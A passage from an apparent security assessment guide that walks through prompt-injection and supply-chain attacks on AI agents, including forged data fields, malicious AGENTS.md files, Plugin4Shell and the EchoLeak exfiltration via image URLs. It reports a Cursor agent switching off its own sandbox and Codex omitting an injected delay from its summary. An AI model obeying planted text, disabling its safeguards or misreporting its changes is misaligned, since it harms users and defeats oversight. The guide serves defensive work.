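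Meta's explanation is specific and its planned fix matches it, but the explanation comes from the company itself and is signed by a lawyer on its incident response team. Even if it is entirely accurate, Meta still chose to connect conversations with strangers to a function that could hand over a user's account. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told SecurityWeek that the industry concentrates on stopping AI from saying bad things and may overlook whether it should be allowed to take the actions it attempts.

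Under either explanation, the address check should be in the code that sends the link, where the model's output cannot change the result. However, with this check, an owner who has lost both the password and access to the old mailbox can no longer use this route and needs another way to prove who they are.

### Agent data injection

The system accepted the Instagram attackers' address without checking it, so they did not have to forge anything. Other systems check facts such as who wrote a message or which button has which number before acting. If the model checks these facts by reading its context, an attacker can try to forge them there.

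In July 2026 researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a company called Largosoft named this attack agent data injection. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, they divide what an agent reads into trusted data, D<sub>T</sub>, which a tool or the agent itself generates, and untrusted data, D<sub>U</sub>, which outsiders can write. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, so that is trusted, while the body is untrusted. I stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, D<sub>A</sub> for the attacker's text, and ∥ means that one text contains the other. The attacker can only write to D<sub>U</sub>, but the effect can differ:

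- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> ∥ D<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D<sub>A</sub>, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub>)). The model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text were among its instructions.
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> ∥ D<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub> ∥ D<sub>A</sub>, D<sub>U</sub>)). The model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data.

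Agent data injection doesn't change the user's task. In the earlier refund dispute, the inflated claim clearly came from the buyer. With this attack, the model would mistake the buyer's figure for the platform's own record.

The attack works because tools mark the boundaries between fields with punctuation, such as quotation marks, brackets and line breaks. A conventional program reads that punctuation by strict rules, so it treats a quotation mark inside the body of an email as part of the body, provided that the mail tool has marked it as such. A model doesn't apply strict rules, and if the body contains something that looks like a second email from a different sender, it may respond as though two emails had arrived. ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to mail, both attributed an attacker's message to a third person in this way. The forgery can work even when its punctuation is wrong. When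 the researchers replaced the quotation marks in the forged record with dollar signs, which no parser would accept, GPT-5.2 still gave the forged answer 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for their default version.

#### Attacks on browsers and coding agents

The researchers tried three attacks on working products. One targeted agents that browse the web. Such an agent receives a summary of each page in which every button has a number, and it clicks a button by giving the number. The attacker posts a product review containing a fake summary entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, it tries to open the rest of that review and buys the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser,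 which gives each button a random label that an attacker can't predict.

The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI through GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss faults in it. In one, a user tells the agent to apply the fix the project's maintainer suggested in a discussion. Limiting the request to the maintainer is a sensible precaution because anyone can post there. An attacker posts a comment containing a fake second comment, with the maintainer's role beside the author's name. The agent treats the fake comment as the maintainer's and runs the attacker's command on the user's computer.

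The remaining attack forges a record of the agent's actions. A user asks the agent to review a proposed change to the code and merge it (add it to the project) if it is sound. The agent first reads the change's description, which the attacker wrote. The description imitates the record of a tool call that fetched the new code and returned something harmless. The model then has no reason to fetch the real code, so it approves the change and the agent merges the malicious code.

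Claude in Chrome and the three coding agents asked the user for approval first, but their requests either omitted which button the agent would click or gave the user no reason to doubt the forged facts.

#### How often it worked

The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by giving them forged records and asking simple questions, such as who had written a comment. The models returned the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common format for records. For attacks on web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

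They then built an agent on GPT-5.2 and ran it on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 agent data injections. None of the added defences let through more than 0.7% of the instruction injections, but most did much worse against forged data:

| Defence | What it does | Success of agent data injection |
|---|---|---|
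| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools | 25.0% |
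| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where each piece of data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with written policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 attacks, because a false sender's name doesn't look like an instruction. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that depart from the user's request, and it let 94 attacks pass because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. The normal version of CaMeL failed to track some untrusted data because of a programming error, which the researchers reported to its developers.

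Strict CaMeL gave complete protection, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 86.5% without an added defence. With either random tags or Progent, the agent still completed more than 80% of tasks, and attacks succeeded roughly half as often. Random tags did little when an attacker added a whole false item to a list, such as a payment in a transaction history that the agent was adding up, because the agent counted the item despite its wrong tag.

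The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably makes instruction injection look better solved than it is. The 935 instruction injections came with AgentDojo, from 2024, while the researchers wrote the 108 data injections for this study. All the results for complete agents also come from one model, released in December 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

A real attacker must also know the format in which the agent receives its data. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the attacker can install a copy and inspect it. For a cloud service, the researchers had to trick the model into revealing the format. Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort varied. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but the team had not heard of a fix. The Hacker News knew of no use of the attack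 outside the laboratory.

For an assessor, the results mean that telling a model which sources to trust isn't enough. The previous section recommended listing where each detail of an action may come from. A model can be wrong about a detail's source, so conventional code should fetch the important details itself. For an agent that applies only a maintainer's fixes, the code would look up the comment's author on GitHub and check that the author is on the project's list of maintainers.

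### Hidden text that sways a judgement

When a model's decision is a score or a ranking, such as a rating of a research paper's quality, code cannot check it against a record the way it can check who wrote a comment. An attacker who shifts the score a little may leave nothing that looks wrong.

In June 2025, readers found hidden instructions in some research papers posted online. The authors had written them for any language model a reviewer might use, asking for a positive review without criticism. Some hid the text by writing it in white on a white page. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classed such instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy.

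Early tests of whether the instructions worked had mixed results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test on two papers with GPT-4o. The model still listed weaknesses despite the hidden text, and it had already given the papers average scores of 8.3 and 8 without it, so the test could not show any benefit. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the average rating of 1,441 papers rose by about 0.35 points to 7.21. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reached acceptance rates of up to 100% with very simple instructions. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them, which left little for an attacker to gain.

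A more informative test looks at papers that the model would otherwise have given a low score. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 898 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences, with and without a hidden instruction. They hid it by altering a font so that a person saw ordinary words where software extracted the instruction. Among papers that scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, adding it raised a substantial fraction to 8 or higher, although the effect varied sharply between model families.

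The models also differed before anyone tampered with the papers. On average, Llama-3.3-70B rated the NeurIPS papers 2.43 points higher than human reviewers had, while GPT-5.4 rated the 2025 ICLR papers 0.54 points lower. An assessor therefore has to test the model the system uses on weak submissions.

Some job applicants hide text in their résumés to influence automated screening. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found such text in about 1% of them, or roughly 2,000. In more than 90% of these, applicants had hidden lists of skills or invented experience rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. Some applicants may have been aiming at older software that counts keywords, since part of the collection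 goes back more than six years. The study did not measure whether the hidden text helped applicants get interviews.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden text distorted rankings most when candidates were of similar quality and few used the trick. Rankings followed quality more closely when candidates differed more or many used it. An employer choosing among hundreds of similar graduates is therefore more exposed than one comparing a novice with an expert.

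### Questions for an assessor

For each decision a model makes, an assessor can ask who can start it, which facts it rests on, who could forge those facts, and whether anyone can undo it. For two of the actions open to the online shop's assistant, the answers might be:

| | Refund an order | Change the address on an account |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | Anyone who emails the shop, posts a review or edits a supplier's page | The same people |
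| Which facts does it rest on? | The customer paid this amount and is owed it back | The account holder wants the change |
| Who could forge them? | For the amount, nobody outside the shop if code reads the order record; for the reason, the customer | Anyone, if the assistant relies on a name in an email |
| Can the shop undo it? | Only by getting the customer to pay again | Yes, until the next parcel leaves |

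The person who starts a decision may not be the one who influences it. A recruiter starts a ranking, but every candidate supplies part of the text it is based on. The assessor should list who can start a decision and who can influence it, including people without an account, such as those who contact a support assistant because they can't log in.

The assessor can find out which facts affect a decision by running the same case twice with one fact changed, such as the sender's name or a line of hidden text in a résumé. *ResumeShield* (2026), a set of tests for screening systems, counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed. If a forged fact changes the decision, the assessor should look for code that checks that fact against a source the forger cannot write to. A score has no such source, so a person can instead read a sample of the rejected cases without seeing the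 model's verdict.

Whether a decision can be undone depends partly on how soon someone notices it. A shopper will probably see an unwanted order when the confirmation arrives, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a weaker candidate used hidden text to rank higher. Meta took 44 days to notice the intrusion at Instagram. It could then cancel the reset links and make people log in again, but it could not take back any private messages the intruders had already read.

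## Checking a coding assistant

Early coding assistants suggested lines of code, and a programmer decided whether to keep them. A coding agent can also edit a project's files, run commands and install software. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILLSHIELD*, it does so with the developer's privileges. The computer it runs on often holds passwords and access keys for other systems. An inventory of such an agent's actions includes almost anything the developer could do at the keyboard.

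An assessor needs to check the code the agent writes, the text it reads and the extensions people have added to it. Insecure code mainly endangers whoever runs or uses the finished program. Hostile text and compromised extensions endanger the developer's computer and every system the developer can log in to.

### Weak code

The security firm Tenzai used five AI coding tools to build the same three applications and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting applications. Every tool wrote code open to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server fetch an address the attacker chooses, possibly on an internal system the attacker can't reach directly. None of the applications protected against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website sends a request from the browser of a visitor who is logged in to the application, and the application accepts it because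 of that login. None set the security headers that make a browser block some common attacks.

An application works normally without such protection, so a programmer who tests only whether customers can log in and place an order won't notice that it is missing. An assessor should also test whether the application blocks requests it shouldn't allow, for example by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's order.

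Tenzai's sample of 15 applications is small, and its total counts a missing header the same as a flaw that exposes every customer's records. The study also can't show whether human programmers would have done better. Escape.tech, another security firm, scanned 5,600 online applications that people had built mainly by describing to an AI tool what they wanted, and found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and more than 400 exposed secrets. That is far fewer vulnerabilities per application than Tenzai found, probably because a scan of thousands of sites looks for less than a close study of 15.

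By one count, at least 35 vulnerabilities published in March 2026 came directly from AI-generated code, up from 15 in February and 6 in January. Programmers may have used more AI-generated code, or investigators may have become better at tracing it, so the rise doesn't mean the code got worse. Coding assistants were already producing vulnerable code in 2021, when Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 security-sensitive programming tasks. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

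These figures all count flaws, not break-ins. An attacker can exploit such a flaw without influencing the assistant, and gains whatever permissions the finished application has.

### Package names that do not exist

Most programs use packages of ready-made code, which programmers download from public libraries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Because a model predicts a package's name like any other text, it can produce a plausible name for a package that nobody has published. If an attacker registers that name, the next developer who follows the same suggestion will install the attacker's code.

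In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers ran a set of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker depends on this repetition, because registering a name is useless unless a model suggests it again. Current models are several generations newer, and an agent may be able to look up a package before installing it, so these rates are a poor guide to today's products.

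A related mistake gives some idea of what developers do with a bad suggestion. The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae, four AI code editors built on Microsoft's VS Code, inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions but downloaded extensions from a different library, Open VSX, where some of them did not exist. Anyone could claim the missing names, although no model had invented them. The security firm Koi registered several and uploaded harmless placeholders. At least 500 people installed the one for PostgreSQL, a database program. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since fixed the problem.

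Koi's test confirmed that people will install an extension because their editor recommends it, though no attacker took part. When an agent installs packages by itself, the developer loses the chance to notice an odd name. Because the danger begins when someone registers the name, an assessor should check not only that a package exists but also who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether anyone on the project chose it.

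### The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

Programmers often leave guidance for coding agents in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. The file might name the tools to use or explain how to run a project's tests. The agent treats the file as guidance from the people in charge of the project, so anyone who can put one in the project's folder may be able to direct the agent.

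Forever Security, a firm that monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, reported such an attack on 22 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the firm's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. The package was part of a campaign that Forever said had gone unnoticed for about two years. The instruction to install it was in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

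A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking or giving permission. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program but not before opening a text file, because text does nothing by itself. It becomes dangerous when an agent that can run commands treats it as instructions. In Forever's test, described in Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), a web page saved the file as the visitor left the page. The customer's file could have arrived this way, but Forever has not established that it did.

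The researchers then tried the customer's file on Codex. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. For Claude Code they wrote a file of their own, with a different aim:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
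|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The attacker's AGENTS.md | The researchers' CLAUDE.md |
| What the agent did | Changed its own settings and installed the package | Changed its settings to send its requests to the researchers' server |
| How often | More than 90% of attempts | About 50% |
| What the attacker would gain | A command that runs in every later Codex session on that computer | The user's login token, and a way to pose as the model in later sessions |

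The researchers used the captured token to take over the account without running any code on the victim's computer. The file was also designed to make Claude Code start a helper agent that would immediately connect through the researchers' server. This let them run code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as giving the 50% figure for the settings change, though some reports apply it to running code.

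The researchers called Claude Code "much harder to fool". It normally asks a person to approve a change like this one and often refuses suspicious changes. But the two rates come from different files with different goals, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much safer one product is than the other.

The attacker controlled one text file and used the agent's permission to change its own settings and install software. A real agent is confirmed to have tried to follow the file's instructions on a customer's computer. Because Forever blocked the installation, the rest of the attack, including the token theft, comes from Forever's own tests. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the customer's file also contained instructions to steal session tokens, but in the fuller account only the researchers' file did.

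The risk depends heavily on how often people run agents in this folder. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, half of Forever's customers do so at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These customers pay Forever to monitor their agents, so they may use agents more than most companies do, and the share elsewhere could be lower.

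Forever doesn't treat this as a bug that OpenAI or Anthropic could patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. The design works as long as only the project's own people can write to the folder. An assessor should therefore ask who can add files to each folder where an agent runs.

### Hostile code, tickets and web pages

An attacker can also deliver an instruction file inside a package. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the company's AI Red Team (staff who attack systems in order to test them) describes a controlled demonstration. The team made a simple program that printed a greeting and gave it a malicious library. The attack then went as follows:

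1. Codex prepared the project, and the library's code ran as part of the setup.
2. The library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file.
3. A developer asked for an ordinary change. Codex followed the file and also inserted a five-minute delay into the program.
4. Codex left the delay out of its summary of the change, as the attacker's text had instructed.

The red team used a library it controlled to exploit Codex's authority to edit the project and report on its own work. The attack harmed nobody because the red team owned the program. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library.

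OpenAI's point about the break-in is fair, because a malicious library can already run code. But in the demonstration, the developer who might otherwise catch the change also receives a false report. A developer who reads only that summary would approve the delay, even though they could see it in the changed lines. OpenAI's answer also doesn't cover the file in the Downloads folder, because a web page that saves a text file can't run code on the visitor's computer.

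Researchers published similar demonstrations in July 2026. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, used Claude Code to show that a GitHub repository (a project's shared files) can look clean and still lead an agent to open a remote connection for an attacker. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how instructions hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can make an agent open sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

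Even an agent that looks for security flaws can be attacked through the code it has to read. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on Claude Code and Codex in that role. The forged maintainer comments described in the previous section instead reached coding agents through a public discussion of a bug.

None of these demonstrations measures how often an ordinary developer would meet such an attack. Wu and colleagues cite a test in which six models complied with 46–80% of malicious requests to run code when no defence was in place. But the test doesn't separate a user's own harmful requests from instructions hidden in a project, so the range can't be used as a rate of prompt injection.

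#### Approval prompts and trusted folders

An approval prompt or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, may not stop such attacks. Forever tested both when it attacked the web browsers built into five coding products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that in Cursor, a web page showed the developer a "Start setup" button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one key press. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page hadn't told it to.

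The command only opened a calculator, and the attack didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October. But any agent that can turn off its own sandbox can also do so by mistake, so an assessor should check whether the agent can change that setting at all.

The researchers attacked Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop using a hostile project with a link to one of its own files. When a developer clicked the link, the file could read the rest of the disk. On the researchers' machine, it collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October.

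Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had already chosen to trust the project's folder when prompted. However, Anthropic accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone clicks "Trust", and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". The developer did make a choice, but agreeing to let an assistant work on a project does not obviously mean agreeing to let a file in that project read everything else on the computer.

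### Plugins that change after review

A plugin adds abilities to a coding agent, such as new commands or a connection to another service. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins for Claude Code run without a sandbox and inherit all the user's permissions. One part of a plugin can start another, so a user who approves an installation may also be allowing a script to run and an MCP server to connect without separate approval.

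A reviewer can read a plugin's code before people install it, but the author can change the code later. Marketplaces therefore pin the plugin to the reviewed version. The pin is an identifier calculated from the version's contents, so altered code should have a different identifier.

In September 2026 the security firm AIR reported a flaw, which it called Plugin4Shell, in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI used these pins. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still looked correct.

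Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace approves a new version, the attacker's substitute can reach people who installed the plugin long before. The model makes no mistake in this attack, so training it to resist prompt injection would not help. The agent's ordinary code has to compare the version it received with the version it requested.

The attacker must first control a repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and altering it later or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR has evidence that both are realistic. A plugin it built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. AIR also found 925 hijacked skills (packages of instructions for agents) that had reached 134,000 agents. Neither figure is a count of Plugin4Shell victims. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents using the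 flaw but reported no use by criminals.

AIR told the vendors in June, and their responses differed:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google has deprecated the product |

GitHub replied that its platform blocks the misleading names the attack depends on, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories on other platforms. A company that allows only plugins hosted on GitHub is less exposed, but Copilot still lacks the check. Google directs Gemini CLI users to its newer product, Antigravity, but those who stay on Gemini CLI remain vulnerable.

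### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor said the tampered copy affected up to 5,000 users, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Phorion, a security firm that specialises in Apple computers, found the copy on Open VSX, and Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) draws on Phorion's analysis.

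The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to set up remote access through SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer. First it added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in as the user. Then it opened a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to get into the machine. It also added itself to the programs that start with the computer, so it would run again after a restart.

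The extension sent out the user's name and email address, along with details about the machine. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings whose names suggested that they held passwords or access keys. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, noted that these names would show the attacker which computers were worth breaking into first.

The remote access failed on many computers because it needs the SSH service to be running, and turning that service on requires administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. On Macs, a faulty check often made the malicious code skip trying to turn it on. Hall warned that the attacker's key would still work on a Mac where the user had already turned on remote login or did so later.

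Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that the extension installed the key and the startup program and sent out information about the machines. This harm is confirmed, but Cursor's figure of 5,000 is an upper limit, not a count of compromised computers. None of the three reports describes an attacker logging in to a developer's machine.

The attacker controlled an extension with a trusted name and used the developer's ordinary permissions. The attack did not involve Claude's model. Microsoft, which analysed the code, confirmed with Anthropic that nobody had breached Anthropic's systems. Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace and rebuilt it.

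In July 2025 the security firm Kaspersky reported that a developer had lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the programming language Solidity in Cursor. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* notes that the fake ranked fourth in Open VSX's search results and the real extension eighth. The fake extension installed a program that steals passwords and wallet data, which probably led to the loss. It would have endangered a developer in any editor that used Open VSX, with or without an AI model.

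#### Malware that uses the assistant

Some attackers have put malware on a developer's computer and then used the coding assistant they found there. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. The malware used AI tools that developers had already installed, and those tools' access to files, to search the computer for secrets. It then posted what it collected, including real credentials, in public repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts.

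Pillar Security describes a later attack on a GitHub project. The attacker obtained a token with control over the repository, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious VS Code extension, all in under 45 minutes. The extension contained code meant to get local coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. Pillar documents the damage to the project, but the code's purpose alone doesn't prove that anyone's data was stolen.

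In both cases, malware had to run before the attacker could use the assistant, so a defence against prompt injection would not have kept the attacker out. An assistant that can read the whole disk still makes secrets easier to find, because the attacker can describe them in plain language instead of programming a search for each type.

### Signs to look for

An assessor can check a developer's computer for traces of these attacks:

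| Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Downloads folder and newly copied projects | An AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file that nobody on the team wrote |
| The agent's settings | An unfamiliar server, a changed command, or an address for the model that the user did not set |
| The project's list of packages | A package that nobody chose, especially a new one from an unknown publisher |
| Installed extensions | Version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension |
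| The agents' own versions | Claude Code before 2.1.179, Codex before 0.146.0, or any copy of Gemini CLI |
| The list of SSH keys that can log in | An entry labelled "svc-telemetry" |
| Programs that start with the computer | An unexpected entry, such as a Windows task called SysMon |
| Recent changes to the code | Lines that the agent's summary does not mention |

Some of these need further checking. Microsoft has a genuine monitoring tool called Sysmon, so the assessor has to check what the task runs. A legitimate instruction file can also contain a line that someone added later. NVIDIA recommends watching such files for unexpected changes, and a team that keeps them under version control can see who changed each line. The assessor should read a suspicious file in a plain text editor rather than ask the agent to explain it, which would put the text in the agent's context.

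The settings are worth checking even if the instruction file is gone. In Forever's test on Codex, the settings change applied to the whole computer, so deleting the AGENTS.md file would have left the attacker's command in place. Uninstalling the tampered Claude Code extension can also leave its startup program running. Cursor advises users to disconnect an affected machine from the network, repair or rebuild it, and use a different computer to replace every password and key that was on the affected machine.

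## Checking a model that has access to private data

A hijacked coding agent mainly endangers what one developer can reach, but an office assistant may be able to search a whole company's records. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Microsoft Teams chats for relevant material (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Ordinary software adds the results to the model's context, and the model uses them to write its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

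The search may run with the permissions of the employee who asked the question or of a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. If those permissions are too broad, the assistant can give private data to the wrong employee even without an attack. Even with the right permissions, text written by an outsider can make the model fetch data that the employee is allowed to see and send it out of the company.

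### When the asker should not have had access

In 2021, a payroll clerk at a hypothetical company saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff. Nobody misuses it, because nobody outside payroll knows it is there. In 2026, the company installs an assistant, and a new employee asks it what team leaders usually earn. The assistant searches the company's files, finds the spreadsheet, and answers with names and salaries.

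The employee asked an honest question and had permission to open the file. The mistake was five years old, but before the assistant was introduced, a curious colleague would have had to find the right folder. Now the assistant can draw on the file even if the person asking doesn't know it exists.

A service account can cause the same leak even if every folder has the right permissions. The storage system checks the account's permissions, not the employee's, so if the account can read payroll files, the model could reveal their contents to any employee. Telling the model to discuss salaries only with managers wouldn't reliably prevent this.

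A system is safer when conventional code applies the asker's permissions before the model sees anything. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a test system this way in *OMNI-LEAK*. When a user without the right privileges asks a question, the model that queries the database can't read the private table or learn that it exists. Such a user gains nothing by tricking the model, because it has no private information to reveal.

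The code also has to verify who made a request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click, so any other extension in the browser could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. The attacker did not have to write any instructions for the model, because the forged click started a legitimate built-in task.

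### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Correct permissions do not stop an attacker who waits for someone with access to ask the model a question. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found such an attack on Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Only a company's staff could use its Copilot, but anyone could email them. The attack also assumed that the recipient used Copilot at least occasionally and that the message, which was plain text with no attachment, got past the spam filter (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

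The attacker planted the instructions by sending that email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs wrote the email as ordinary business instructions to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames the shortage of real injections for training such classifiers.

The email then had to turn up in a search. Many retrieval systems represent each passage of text as a point, with passages about similar things close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. A short email about one subject occupies one point, so few questions would retrieve it. Aim Labs, which did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, sent a long email that touched on many common workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how many questions an average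 employee could have asked before Copilot retrieved the email.

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, its context contained both the company's documents and the outsider's instructions, which told the model to select the most sensitive information it had. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was in effect Hardy's confused deputy. The attack could take only what was in the context then, such as earlier messages in the chat and the documents retrieved for the question. An employee who asked about holiday rules would have exposed much less than one who asked about a planned merger.

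Getting the data out was harder. Copilot could not send email by itself, so Aim Labs used an image with the stolen data in its address, which the browser requests as soon as it displays the answer. Microsoft had two defences here:

- Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company from its answers. However, the filter recognised only some of the ways to write them.
- The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites. One of them, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch a page from any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

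An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, and worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker. Using the Teams service instead removed that step. Security researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The victim still has to ask Copilot something, but people who have the assistant do that anyway. The email also included an instruction not to cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

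#### The repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory, numbered CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs published its research. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Microsoft said that no attacker had reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft is best placed to know, since the attack used its servers, but no outside party has published a check of its records.

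Aim's publications disagree about whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have helped. Yet Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says that customers can configure Copilot to ignore external email, which would have stopped the attack before retrieval. The disagreement may arise because this setting was added with the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

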